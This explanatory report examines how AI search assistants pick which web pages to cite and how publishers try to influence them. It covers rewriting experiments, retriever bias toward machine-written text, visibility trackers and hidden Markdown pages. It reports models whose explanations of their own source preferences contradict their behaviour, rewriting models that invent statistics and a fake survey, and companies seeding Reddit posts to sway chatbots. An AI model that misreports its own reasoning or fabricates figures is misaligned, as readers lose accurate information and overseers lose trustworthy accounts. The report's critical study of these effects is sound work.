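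Newer work supports the importance of relevance, at least for retrieval. Chen and Koudas measured fourteen features, and only two passed all five of their statistical tests across all pages. These were how well the title matched the question and how well the best-matching paragraph did. Pages that scored one standard deviation higher on either feature had about 15% more citations. Relevance mattered less after retrieval. ChatGPT's ranking explained 26.8% of its choice among the pages it retrieved, and adding relevance and every other page feature raised this only to 32.5%.

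Publishers' names can influence a model when it has little other information. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and products, and attributed each fact to an invented source. The models tended to choose facts from government agencies over those from newspapers, and facts from either over those from private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. But repeating the claim from a less preferred source could reverse the preference. Chen and Koudas found that publishers' names had little effect on real questions with full product descriptions, so reputation may matter mainly when the other evidence is evenly balanced.

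Models may also judge credibility by whether a statement sounds like something its source would say. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an experiment with empty New Age statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People found the scientist more credible, but the models preferred the spiritual leader in ten of twelve combinations of model and question format. When the researchers rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, which made them no more meaningful, the models switched to the scientist.

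If publishers ask an assistant which sources it prefers, its explanations need checking against its behaviour. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had language models explain such preferences and turned the explanations into rules, some specific to one subject area. Wan and colleagues, however, found little connection between the passages that models rated as convincing and those that swayed their answers. Schuster and colleagues found a closer match, but in 38 of 195 comparisons the models named one kind of source as more credible and then favoured the other.

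### Do assistants favour text written by language models?

Many search systems use neural retrievers, which turn questions and passages into lists of numbers and look for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. For *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had language models rewrite scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages without changing the meaning. Human judges found nearly all the rewritten versions as relevant as the originals, but the neural retrievers tended to rank the rewritten versions higher. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found no such consistent preference in older systems that match keywords.

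One explanation is that neural retrievers overrate predictable text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues this using perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. Text from a language model usually has low perplexity because the model picks likely words.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) confirmed the bias in some retrievers and traced it to their training. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, they tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. Five had been trained on questions paired with relevant passages, and these favoured the machine-written versions on every dataset, although nine of the 70 differences were not statistically significant. Results for the other eight were mixed. Three of these had been trained without such pairs, and training them on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions with labelled passages,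 moved them towards machine-written text. The passages that people had labelled relevant in MS MARCO were also more predictable (lower in perplexity) than the rest, so a retriever could learn to associate predictable wording with relevance. However, perplexity can't fully explain the bias, because its correlation with the retrievers' scores was tiny (−0.03 at most).

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also concluded that the bias comes from training. It became pronounced when they trained retrievers on machine-written text. Labelled examples may introduce other biases too. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, found that retrievers favoured self-contained summaries of mainstream topics over niche or fragmentary text, whatever the question.

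The language model that reads the retrieved pages may have a similar bias. In *AIs Favoring AIs*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between products or between academic papers from their descriptions. The models favoured the descriptions that language models had written.

None of this shows that today's assistants favour machine-written pages. OpenAI doesn't disclose which retriever ChatGPT uses, and neither of the 2026 citation studies recorded whether a person or a model had written each page. If deployed systems do have this bias, publishers who draft with a language model get an advantage without trying to.

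### How much assistants differ

Assistants differ more in their sources than in their recommendations. Chen and Chen found that any two of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity named the same well-known brand for 76% to 81% of questions, even though Perplexity took almost a quarter of its sources from social media and ChatGPT took none. When the researchers translated questions into five other languages, Claude still used many of the same sites, often English ones, while ChatGPT used almost entirely different ones.

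Even the number of sources an assistant cites depends on which product researchers test. Chen and Koudas found 2.0 cited pages per answer for ChatGPT and 10.1 for Gemini, while Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. Rijo reports that the marketing firm Semrush found the opposite order across 126 million US prompts, with 15.4 sources per response for ChatGPT and 3.3 for Gemini. Chen and Koudas used small models through APIs, which may explain much of the difference. Versions of the same assistant also differ, and the number of candidates changed between ChatGPT 5.2 and 5.5. A publisher who tailors a page to ChatGPT may therefore be tailoring it to a model that OpenAI will soon replace.

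### What a publisher can change

Publishers can act on relevance more easily than on the other preferences. Ines could title a page with a question people ask, such as which kettle is quietest, and answer it in a paragraph that makes sense by itself. The paragraph needn't be at the top, since the best-matching paragraph in the pages that Chen and Koudas examined was typically almost halfway down. She can also let search crawlers read her site and make sure her text loads without JavaScript, since pages that needed it had about 11% fewer citations from Gemini than other pages on the same site.

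A site owner has less influence over independent coverage, because other people decide whether to write about her. She also can't choose the queries an assistant writes, the order in which the model reads the results, or what the model learned about her site in training.

Some of the most popular advice is about features that are easy to add, and it may rest on a misleading comparison. Across all websites, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations. Compared with other pages of the same site, they had 3.4% fewer, which could be chance. FAQ blocks are more common on websites that assistants cite a lot anyway. Summary boxes, author details and machine-readable labels also lost their apparent advantage when compared within the same site, and the number of tables on a page made no reliable difference. Ines may have relied on the same kind of misleading comparison when she copied the tables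 on her rivals' kettle reviews. But all these comparisons are between existing pages, and only an experiment that edits a page can show whether the edit increases citations.

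## Does rewriting a page to suit an assistant work?

Researchers have tested this by editing thousands of pages, and their results range from large gains to losses. The results depend largely on what the researchers counted as success and whether the assistant had to find the page before reading it.

### The experiment that started GEO

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test. They collected 10,000 queries, kept 1,000 for testing, and saved the text of Google's top five results for each. They picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, such as adding quotations or simplifying the language. GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, read all five pages and wrote an answer with citations.

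To measure a page's visibility, the researchers counted the words in the sentences that cited it and gave later sentences less weight:

visibility = sum of (words in each citing sentence × e^(−p/n)) ÷ words in the whole answer

Here p is the sentence's position in the answer and n is the number of sentences. Suppose a two-sentence answer about kettles cites Ines for its 20-word first sentence and a rival for its 30-word second sentence. Ines scores 20 × e^(−1/2) ÷ 50 = 0.24, and the rival scores 30 × e^(−1) ÷ 50 = 0.22. The researchers then rescaled the scores in each answer to add up to 100%, which gives Ines 52% of the visibility, although only 40% of the words cite her page. The discount for later sentences is based on how clicks decline down a list of search results, but nobody had checked whether people read AI answers that way.

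An unedited page had 19.3% of the visibility on average, close to the one-fifth expected with five sources. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Keyword stuffing, an old search engine trick, lowered it to 17.7%. In a smaller test on Perplexity, quotations raised a page's visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%, and keyword stuffing again did not help.

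Marketers still quote the best result as "up to 40%". Martinez (2026) objects in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, that people often present this figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The model had already received the page, so the experiment couldn't show whether an edit helps an assistant find it. Even in the Perplexity test, the researchers uploaded the pages as files.

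Martinez also points out that nothing required the added facts to be true. In one example, the rewriting model attributed a figure on Swiss chocolate consumption to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132.4%.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried editing all five pages at once. When they added citations to every page, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% on average and the page it ranked first lost 30.3%. They argued that GEO could "democratize the digital space", because small creators who can't collect as many links as a large company could still improve their text.

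The exchange was smaller than the percentages suggest, because the five shares always add up to 100%. If the first page started with 38% of the visibility and the fifth with 10%, moving 11.5 percentage points from one to the other would produce both figures, a 30% loss and a 115% gain. The fifth page was also already near the top of Google's results, while a small site on the third page of results would never have reached the model. The gain depended on the kind of edit too. When all five pages had more fluent prose instead of more citations, the fifth-ranked page gained just 2.2%.

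### A less encouraging test

Two years later, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues tested most of the same edits in *C-SEO Bench* (2025) and found that they hardly worked. They used more than 1,900 queries in six domains. Three involved recommending products (retail goods, video games and books), and three involved answering questions (from web searches, the news and debates). They measured how many places a page moved up in the order in which the model cited its sources.

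Only three of 54 tests showed a statistically significant improvement, and none of the three involved answering questions. The most successful edit put a short, structured summary at the top of the page. For retail products, it moved pages up by an average of 0.36 places: 61% stayed where they were, 26% rose and 13% fell. Adding statistics moved pages down by about half a place for web questions and by 0.8 places for debates.

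Those results came from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, no edit produced a significant gain, and every edit lowered the average rank of retail products.

The researchers also reordered the pages in the model's context without changing their text. Putting a retail page first raised it by 2.77 places in the answer, more than seven times the gain from the best edit. They concluded that traditional SEO still matters more than rewriting for a language model. This comparison is too favorable to SEO, because the researchers put the page first by hand, while a publisher who pays for SEO may get no closer to the top. But the result fits the other evidence that a page's rank in the assistant's own search strongly affects whether it gets cited.

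Puerto and colleagues also varied how many competing publishers used an edit, starting with one of ten pages and increasing the number until all ten had it. The average gain shrank steadily towards zero. Much of the decline occurs because one page can't move up a list unless another moves down. Readers could still benefit if all ten descriptions became clearer, but the sellers as a group would gain no places.

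### Why the two studies disagree

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to measurement. If an assistant used to give Ines's review one sentence and now gives it three, the review's share of the words goes up, but it may still be the second source cited. Aggarwal and colleagues would record a gain where Puerto and colleagues would record none.

Puerto and colleagues also argue that the earlier paper's own figures support their findings, because its scores fall when adjusted for position. That argument is weak, because adding quotations raised the plain word count from 19.5% to 27.8% and the position-adjusted count by nearly as much, from 19.3% to 27.2%. But even the adjusted count mixes length with position, so it can't show whether the page moved up the order.

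The models differed as well. In 2025, Wu and colleagues repeated the nine edits with the same queries and measure, but a newer model wrote the answers. The table shows a page's average share of the visibility after each edit.

| Edit | GPT-3.5 (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| Added quotations | 27.2% | 23.1% |
| Added statistics | 25.2% | 19.9% |
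| More fluent prose | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| Added citations | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Technical terms | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Simpler language | 22.0% | 20.9% |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3% | 22.1% |
| Unusual words | 20.5% | 19.2% |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7% | 18.1% |

The advantage of adding statistics almost vanished and that of quotations halved, but better prose kept most of its effect. The model may not be the only reason for these changes, because Wu and colleagues took their five pages per query from a stored web collection instead of Google.

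The choice of tasks probably explains less. Only the later study included product recommendations, but its edits also failed on ordinary web questions, which made up a large part of the earlier study.

### Learning the rules from an assistant

The nine edits were guesses about what a model might like. Wu and colleagues built a system called AutoGEO that works out the preferences from a model's own answers. For each query, a model reads five pages and writes an answer, and the system calculates how visible each page is. It then takes the most and the least visible page and passes them through four steps, each of which is a language model with its own instructions:

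1. An explainer compares the two pages and describes how they differ.
2. An extractor condenses the explanation into short insights.
3. A merger combines the insights from thousands of queries into candidate rules. It works in batches, then merges the results of the batches.
4. A filter removes rules that are vague or don't seem to reflect a real preference.

Many of the resulting rules sound like ordinary writing advice. One is to cover a topic comprehensively, and another, for shopping questions, is to give step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations. A language model then rewrites pages to follow the whole list. The researchers also trained a much smaller model to do the rewriting at under 1% of the cost. Its training rewarded making a page more visible, following the rules and keeping the original meaning.

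When Gemini wrote the answers, rewriting a page with AutoGEO raised its share of the visibility from 19.4% to 34.9% on Aggarwal and colleagues' queries, and from 20.2% to 43.8% on a set of research questions. The gains varied a lot between models. On shopping questions, the share rose from 18.3% to 34.1% with Gemini but only from 20.7% to 23.5% with Claude.

The rules depended more on the subject than on the model. For the same research questions, the rules for any two of Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by 79% to 84%. The rules for shopping overlapped with those for the other two sets of questions by only 35% to 40%. A publisher could use much the same rules for several assistants, but a shop and a history site would need different rules.

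Wu and colleagues call their approach cooperative because the answers mostly stayed as good as before. In one exception, Claude's answers to the research questions fell from 96.5 to 85.0 on precision, one of two measures of how faithful an answer is to its sources.

### When the assistant has to find the page first

All these experiments gave the model a fixed set of pages. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead built a search system around the model, using 171,003 web documents. A keyword search picked candidates, a second model reordered them, and GPT-5 mini wrote an answer from the top ten. The researchers rewrote a page that had reached the top ten, put it back in the collection and ran the same query again.

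On average, rewriting the main text made a page less likely to get through every step. AutoGEO did worst, with the model citing 50% of the chosen pages before the rewrite and 39% afterwards. The long rewrites diluted the words that people search for. Edits that added technical or unusual words had a similar problem, since a page that says "somnolence" no longer matches a search for "sleeping".

This test was harsh in two ways. Every chosen page had started in the top ten, so at that step a rewrite could only keep it there or push it out. The keyword search also penalized any change of vocabulary. With keyword search, the share of AutoGEO's pages in the top 20 search results fell from 58% to 37%. When the researchers switched to a neural retriever, which compares meanings, the share fell only from 68% to 66%. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's search matches queries by meaning, so it probably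 behaves more like the neural retriever.

Edits to a page's title, headings, short description and machine-readable labels worked better. They raised the share of pages in the top 20 from 58% to 71% on average and the citation rate from 50% to 52%. The model rarely quoted these parts in its answers, but they helped the search system find the page.

### Tests on the live web

Commercial assistants use search systems and models that no laboratory can copy exactly. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), Kong, Wang and colleagues published pages for 80 fictional brands. They gave each brand its own uncommon product category to reduce interference from existing brands and pages. Each brand had six versions of one product, with identical specifications and almost identical prices. One version kept its original text, and the other five were each rewritten using a different optimization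 method, including methods related to AutoGEO and the 2023 method of adding statistics. The researchers gave the links to ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok and asked each assistant to rank the six versions.

One aggressive method, which repeatedly revises its text based on a model's rankings, came first for 66% to 76% of the brands. It had an advantage on ChatGPT because the researchers had tuned it on ChatGPT's rankings. No other version came first for more than about a fifth of the brands. Any two assistants agreed on the best version for only 49% to 66% of brands. When Claude read the same texts through its API, it ranked the aggressive method last on average and most often chose the original.

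The order of the links mattered here too. The aggressive method won 74% of the brands on ChatGPT when its link came last and 94% when it came first. Because the assistants received the links, even this experiment on the live web didn't test whether they would have found the pages on their own.

Observational studies include that step, but they can't show what effect an edit had. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (Moore and Dunne, 2026) analysed about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, along with 10,000 of the cited pages. Moore and Dunne both work at Discovered Labs, which runs a platform for tracking AI citations. The 19 companies whose markets they covered all sell business software.

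Their main result agrees with that of Chen and Koudas. Pages that shared more words with the questions had more citations, about 30% more for each standard deviation of overlap. Popular checklist items, such as FAQ blocks and fast loading, had little or no effect once the researchers compared pages within the same site. The two groups worked independently, although both looked at commercial questions.

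The 30% figure needs some caution. Analysts at Discovered Labs wrote the questions for the company's own clients, and shared wording predicted citations far better on the clients' pages than on their competitors', perhaps because the analysts had picked up the clients' vocabulary. Moore and Dunne also used the patterns from before April 2026 to predict each page's citations in April, but the predictions explained only 1.8% of the variation.

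A citation is worth little to many publishers unless somebody clicks on it. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) studied visits from ChatGPT to the site of their own company, Glasp, in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*. The site has hundreds of thousands of pages that answer questions about YouTube videos. In January 2026, Glasp began turning the titles of these pages into questions and rewriting their summaries as self-contained answers of two or three sentences. It also merged duplicate addresses and created pages at nonexistent addresses that AI crawlers had tried to visit. It didn't change the rest of the site.

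Watanabe and Nakayashiki estimated that the changes multiplied visits from ChatGPT to the pages in the programme by 1.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.31 to 2.54. Between January and May, these visits grew 6.1-fold, and visits from ChatGPT to the whole site grew 5.7-fold. But visits to the untouched pages also grew 3.5-fold, presumably because more people were using ChatGPT, and the pages in the programme had already been gaining on the others before January. The estimate allows for both trends.

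Even that figure may be a coincidence. The researchers looked for similar jumps at earlier dates, when Glasp had changed nothing, and found some that were nearly as large or larger (p = 0.16). The estimate also includes visits to the new pages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. Glasp could have settled both questions by rewriting a random half of its pages first and the rest later, a test the researchers recommend.

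### Which edits help, and which pages

The safest edit is to add information that people ask for and the page lacks. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six models two versions of a product review that differed in one respect and recorded which they cited first. They ran 252,000 trials with invented brand names. All six models preferred a review if it was on topic, came first in the list, stated a price or was dated 2026 instead of 2019. Technical specifications and evidence for claims helped with most models. Splitting a dense text into neat sections made no consistent difference.

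Ines can add prices to her kettle reviews, and her readers will be glad to have them. Vishwakarma and colleagues also recommend updating timestamps as a quick win, but this is more troublesome because she could do it in a few seconds without testing the kettle again. The advantage of a recent date also came mainly from avoiding an old one, since a recent date beat no date in at most three of the six models.

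Missing information may also be the most common reason why an assistant does not cite a page it has retrieved. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, compared 949 uncited pages with pages that a model had cited for the same query. A language model classified the reasons why pages were not cited, and human annotators agreed with it on 84% of the pairs they checked.

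| Main reason for no citation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The page didn't answer the question, or had outdated facts or the wrong country | 65.5% |
| The system couldn't read the page properly | 23.6% |
| The answer was there but badly presented | 5.4% |
| Something outside the page, such as a better-known source with the same facts | 5.5% |

Each page went into the first category that fitted, so the table may understate the role of presentation. Still, most GEO advice is about presentation and would not have addressed the main problem in most of these cases.

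Tian and colleagues then built a tool that diagnoses why a page wasn't cited, makes a small repair and repeats the process. It raised citation rates by 15% to 40% in relative terms, even for queries that weren't used to make the repairs. It changed about 5% of the text, while generic rewriting changed 25% and made citation less likely on some niche topics. Some pages stayed uncited whatever the tool did, because they faced dominant competitors.

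Rewriting therefore seems to help most when a page already reaches the model but lacks a specific fact, or when the site has a technical fault. It helps a small site much less if the search system never finds it, which weakens the hope that GEO will help small publishers catch up. Among the 45 studies, Martinez found no technique that had a lasting effect across several assistants, either on whether they find a page or on what users do afterwards.

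### Why publishers adapt anyway

Weak evidence won't necessarily stop publishers from rewriting their pages. If Ines thinks her rivals are optimizing, she may worry about being the only one who doesn't. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) gives her some reason to worry. Using Aggarwal and colleagues' measure, it raised the share of rewritten competitors from zero to 80%. An unedited page's visibility fell to an average of 17.99% across these levels, while a page with more fluent prose averaged at least 20%. But at 80%, publishers who had made a single kind of edit had done the extra work only to limit their losses, and were still less visible than an unedited page had been before anyone started.

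Publishers can also easily convince themselves that an edit worked. Even if an edit has no effect on average, some edited pages will get more visitors afterward, and their owners will remember it. Someone who edited a page in January 2026 and saw three times as many visitors from ChatGPT in May would probably credit the edit, although ChatGPT traffic to Glasp's unedited pages grew by more than that.

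Successful sites are also a misleading guide. In Chen and Koudas's data, 43% of the pages on the most-cited quarter of websites had an FAQ block, compared with 23% on the least-cited quarter, so a publisher who studies successful sites may well add one. A language model can write it for almost nothing.

A shop that uses a language model to add statistics to its product descriptions may gain no citations and still show its customers invented numbers. Kong and colleagues ran rewritten product descriptions through an automated checker, which had agreed with human reviewers on all 50 descriptions they compared. It flagged all 80 descriptions with added statistics for numbers that the product's specifications didn't support, and only six of the other 320. The language model had been told to add figures but had none to add, so it made them up.

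## How does the pressure reach publishers, and what do they change?

Ines asked an assistant a dozen questions and wrote down which sites it linked to. Large companies pay to have this done on a much bigger scale, and consultants turn the results into advice for writers. A model's tendency to favor certain pages becomes an instruction such as "put a question in every heading", which may no longer match what the model does. Most figures about this business come from companies that sell tracking or optimization, which gain when publishers worry about their visibility.

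### Dashboards

A visibility tracker repeatedly sends the same questions to several assistants, saves the answers and counts how often each company, website or journalist appears. Muck Rack, which sells a database of journalists to public relations (PR) teams, has sent millions of queries to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, as Ponsford reported for Press Gazette, a journalism trade publication. Muck Rack collected 15 million citations and in March 2026 introduced badges for the journalists and outlets that assistants cite most. Its competitor Cision added a similar dashboard in July. *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR* (Pachal, 2026) reports that valuations in the optimization trade have passed $1 billion. When Walmart announced its chief executive's retirement, its communications team tracked AI answers as well as press coverage.

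Dashboards can also affect what journalists hear about. Muck Rack found an overlap of only 2% between the journalists PR teams pitch most and the journalists AI assistants cite most. The PR firm 5W advises clients to focus more on specialist trade publications. If they do, specialist reporters will get more story ideas from companies that want to appear in AI answers. The 2% figure comes from a vendor, and both firms benefit if companies rethink whom they pitch.

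The counts are noisy. *Marketing to the machines* (Purcell, 2026) cites a test by the research firm SparkToro, which ran 2,961 prompts with 600 volunteers. Two runs of the same prompt had less than a 1% chance of producing the same list of brands. SparkToro's Rand Fishkin concluded that "any tool that gives a ranking position in AI is full of baloney". That is a fair objection to reporting a position from a single answer, but averages over many answers can be steadier, since Chen and Koudas found that a page's citations on odd and even days closely matched.

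Even a steady average may not reflect what users see, because the tracking firm or its customer chooses the questions, and these may differ from the ones people ask. A tracker that uses an API may also get different sources from those shown to users, as Jiang and colleagues found for ChatGPT.

A dashboard can show a company that ChatGPT rarely mentions it, but not why. Part of the reason may be that ChatGPT names brands in its search queries before it reads any page, a pattern that *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches* (Mohanadasan, 2026) traced in 60 conversations. A company missing from those queries may rewrite its website because it controls the site, even though the cause lies in what the model learned in training.

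Customers and consultants fill such gaps with guesses. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* reports that citations per ChatGPT answer in the consultancy's data rose from 5.7 to 10.4 at the start of December 2025. Seer concluded that OpenAI had been "building credibility infrastructure for ads". The timing fits that explanation, but it would also fit an ordinary model update. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady. Advice based on the earlier counts would have gone out of date without any announcement.

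### From a count to an instruction

One of the trade's most popular figures was misquoted to publishers. In May 2026, Muck Rack found that "earned media" made up 84% of AI citations and journalism 27%. A month later, at an advertising festival in Cannes, a marketing executive told an audience of publishers that "84% of AI citations are publishers". *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue* (Ponsford, 2026) reports both versions. A news publisher who heard only the second would have thought journalism's share of AI citations was about three times what Muck Rack had measured.

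Other vendors' figures differ. The consultancy Penta Group found that about 60% of cited material came from companies' own sites or other business sources, according to Axios' *Owned in an AI world* (2026). Fractl, a marketing agency, cites a BuzzStream study that puts news at 14% of citations. The firms may have asked different questions and may sort pages differently. For example, a kettle shop's buying guide is produced by a business, but the kettle manufacturer it praises could count it as earned coverage. Still, a company that trusts Penta's figure over Muck Rack's will rewrite its website rather than hire a PR team.

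Consultants' checklists mix sound advice with guesswork. Zyppy's *7-Step AI Citation Audit Checklist* tells site owners not to rely on JavaScript to display important text, advice that agrees with the evidence from Gemini's citations. The software company Salesforce urges every business that publishes to take an "LLM-first approach" and offers six tips in *Writing for LLMs*. *Generative Engine Optimization*, a research paper by Chen, Wang and colleagues, also advises practitioners to make their pages easy for machines to scan and to "dominate earned media".

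Publishers can also ask an assistant what it tends to cite. Wu and colleagues relied on models' explanations too, but they tested whether the resulting rules worked. Someone who just asks ChatGPT for tips has no such check. The answer may repeat GEO consultants' advice from the web, which would then seem more authoritative because it came from an assistant.

Publishers can copy successful competitors without hiring a consultant, but this spreads whatever those sites have in common, including features that didn't help them succeed. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* that Ezra Eeman of the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA has seen "countless playbooks" with contradictory advice. Eeman also noted that the most-cited source keeps changing, from Wikipedia to Reddit and YouTube.

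### Questions, answers and summaries

Glasp is the clearest case of a publisher rewriting its text for assistants, because its own staff described the changes and explained their purpose. Starting in January 2026, it introduced question titles and short answers.

Axios, an American news site, is a less clear case because it has written short, structured articles for about ten years, since before AI assistants were widely used. It calls the format Smart Brevity. At Cannes, its chief revenue officer, Jacquelyn Cameron, said that language models often take only the top 30% of a page, which suits a site that puts the important facts first. In Chen and Koudas's data, however, the best-matching paragraph was typically almost halfway down the page. Cameron's claim may hold for some assistants, but writers who follow it are relying on a sales executive's description of how assistants work.

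Axios's publisher, Nicholas Johnston, says that journalists should think about making articles easy for language models to "ingest and consume" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Axios publisher says SEO is 'not the answer anymore' for AI search*). He also says that Axios's short articles did not always do well in traditional search. If AI assistants favour short articles, Axios would benefit from a style it already uses, and other newsrooms would have a reason to copy it.

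An essay in *The American Scholar*, quoted by hsu.cy (2025), describes similar advice, which is to announce your intentions and use as many headings as you can. Its summary is that "to get ChatGPT to pay attention, you must write more like ChatGPT".

### Lists in which a company ranks itself first

Assistants often cite lists when people ask for the best product of some kind, so companies publish lists of their own. A maker of accounting software might write "The 10 best accounting programs" and put its own program at the top.

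Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* put 18,084 questions about software to Google Search and five AI products. Between 34% and 47% of the lists they cited, depending on the platform, came from a company promoting its own product. The share varied more by software category, from 12% to 76%. Of the self-promotional lists, 87% ranked the company's own product first and only 16% clearly disclosed the vendor's role. Both firms work in marketing. Their study doesn't show how many such lists existed before AI assistants, and some companies probably wrote theirs for Google.

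The benefit to the company is less certain than the citation. Rijo (2026), in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*, reports figures from Scrunch, a GEO firm that examined 10,000 web addresses cited by assistants. When an assistant cited a company's own list, it mentioned the company in 39% of answers, compared with 19% otherwise, and recommended it in 7%, compared with 4%. These comparisons between answers can't show that the list caused the difference, because a company that publishes a list of accounting programs may be more relevant to questions about accounting programs anyway.

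A list also gives the assistant the names of nine competitors. In *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)*, Makosiewicz (2026) used four months of data from the SEO company Ahrefs and found that an assistant could cite a self-promotional page and then recommend a competitor. Ray (2026) thinks that Google now chooses which companies to recommend separately from which pages to cite (*Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*). If so, a marketing team that counts only citations could keep publishing lists that help its competitors.

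### Pages made for machines

Some publishers now keep a second version of their site for software to read. The usual format is Markdown, plain text with simple symbols for headings and lists, without the page's design or images. In 2024, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed a related convention called llms.txt, a file that describes a website and points language models to its most useful pages.

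The best evidence on llms.txt suggests that it doesn't affect citations. Purcell cites a study of about 300,000 domains in which the SEO company SE Ranking found no relationship between having the file and being cited. Purcell also reports that John Mueller of Google has confirmed that Google doesn't read it. The file has spread anyway. According to Purcell, popular plugins for WordPress, the publishing software, now produce machine-readable versions of a site by default, so many owners have never looked at theirs. We therefore can't tell from the number of llms.txt files how many publishers think they work.

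Purcell co-founded Man of Many, an Australian men's lifestyle site that began serving Markdown to AI crawlers in June 2026. The change took an afternoon because Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, offers it as a setting. Verified AI crawlers that ask for Markdown get it, while people and Google's search crawler get the ordinary page. Both versions contain the same article.

Showing machines different content from what people see is riskier. Search engines call this cloaking, and Google has penalized it since the early 2000s. Mueller asked about pages made only for bots, "Why would they want to see a page that no user sees?" Mobian, an advertising technology company, estimates that about 15% of brands already have Markdown pages. The estimate comes from a vendor and doesn't distinguish brands that copy their existing pages into Markdown from those that write new content for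 machines.

### How Time and Axios sell their prominence

Ponsford's report from Cannes, published on 24 June 2026, describes two publishers turning their visibility in AI answers into a product for advertisers. Axios was telling commercial partners what it knew about "why we're currently popping in the LLMs". *Time*'s chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said that bots visiting its site go to Markdown pages and that *Time* was producing sponsored content specifically for them. *Time* was also working on a "pure data product" that would never appear on the public website.

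By July, *Time* was selling ads aimed at AI agents, programs that browse for people. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* names Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute among the first buyers. The ads are lists of questions and answers about the brand, labeled as sponsored and placed in the Markdown version of an article. Mobian's chief executive argued that influencing an agent may matter more than influencing a person, because a change in what ChatGPT says about a brand could reach all its users.

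Nobody has shown that the advertisements work. Digiday points out that it isn't clear whether language models treat advertising differently from journalism, and that AI companies could later penalize the advertisements as cloaking. When *Time* sells its GEO services, it mainly uses bot traffic to measure its influence, according to Digiday. *Time* gets more requests from AI crawlers than 98% of the nearly 7,000 publisher sites in the network of TollBit, a company that tracks such traffic. But a crawler may be collecting training data, and an assistant can read a page without citing it.

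Forbes and the magazine company Future sell similar services, according to Digiday's *Time pitches GEO insights into a new brand offering*. Future launched its service, Optic, in February 2026 to raise advertisers' visibility in AI answers. In July, Clarkson-Bennett (2026) urged the whole industry to package and sell its influence on AI systems to brands in *How Publishers Can Monetize AI Visibility*.

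Newsrooms have been more cautious in their journalism than in their advertising. According to the Reuters Institute's *Life after SEO* (October 2026), Axios tests questions that readers might ask and tracks how often its journalism appears in the answers. In the same report, Shelby Blackley, who runs search at The Athletic, a sports site, complained that the industry has "such little data". Jessie Willms of the *Guardian* said that a newsroom that hasn't done the SEO basics shouldn't make GEO its first priority. There is good evidence that these newsrooms measure or discuss AI visibility, but hardly any that their reporters choose different stories because of it.

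### Posts on forums

Companies can write the forum posts they want assistants to cite. *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (Axios, October 2025) reported that brands were becoming more active on Reddit. Some of this activity is open advertising, for which Reddit sells tools, and some is disguised.

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and longevity, said they would ban new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They believed companies were secretly promoting these products there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. "Companies are using us for AEO," they wrote, referring to answer engine optimization, another name for GEO. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and members' own use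 of AI. The ban also stopped honest members from starting discussions about either subject.

Moderators can't easily know why somebody posts an advertisement, but some sellers state the purpose openly. 404 Media found that the company RedRover offered "an army of agents publishing blog content & reddit posts" to help clients with search engines and assistants. Wikipedia's editors have also noticed a flood of promotional text from brands that want to influence AI tools, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

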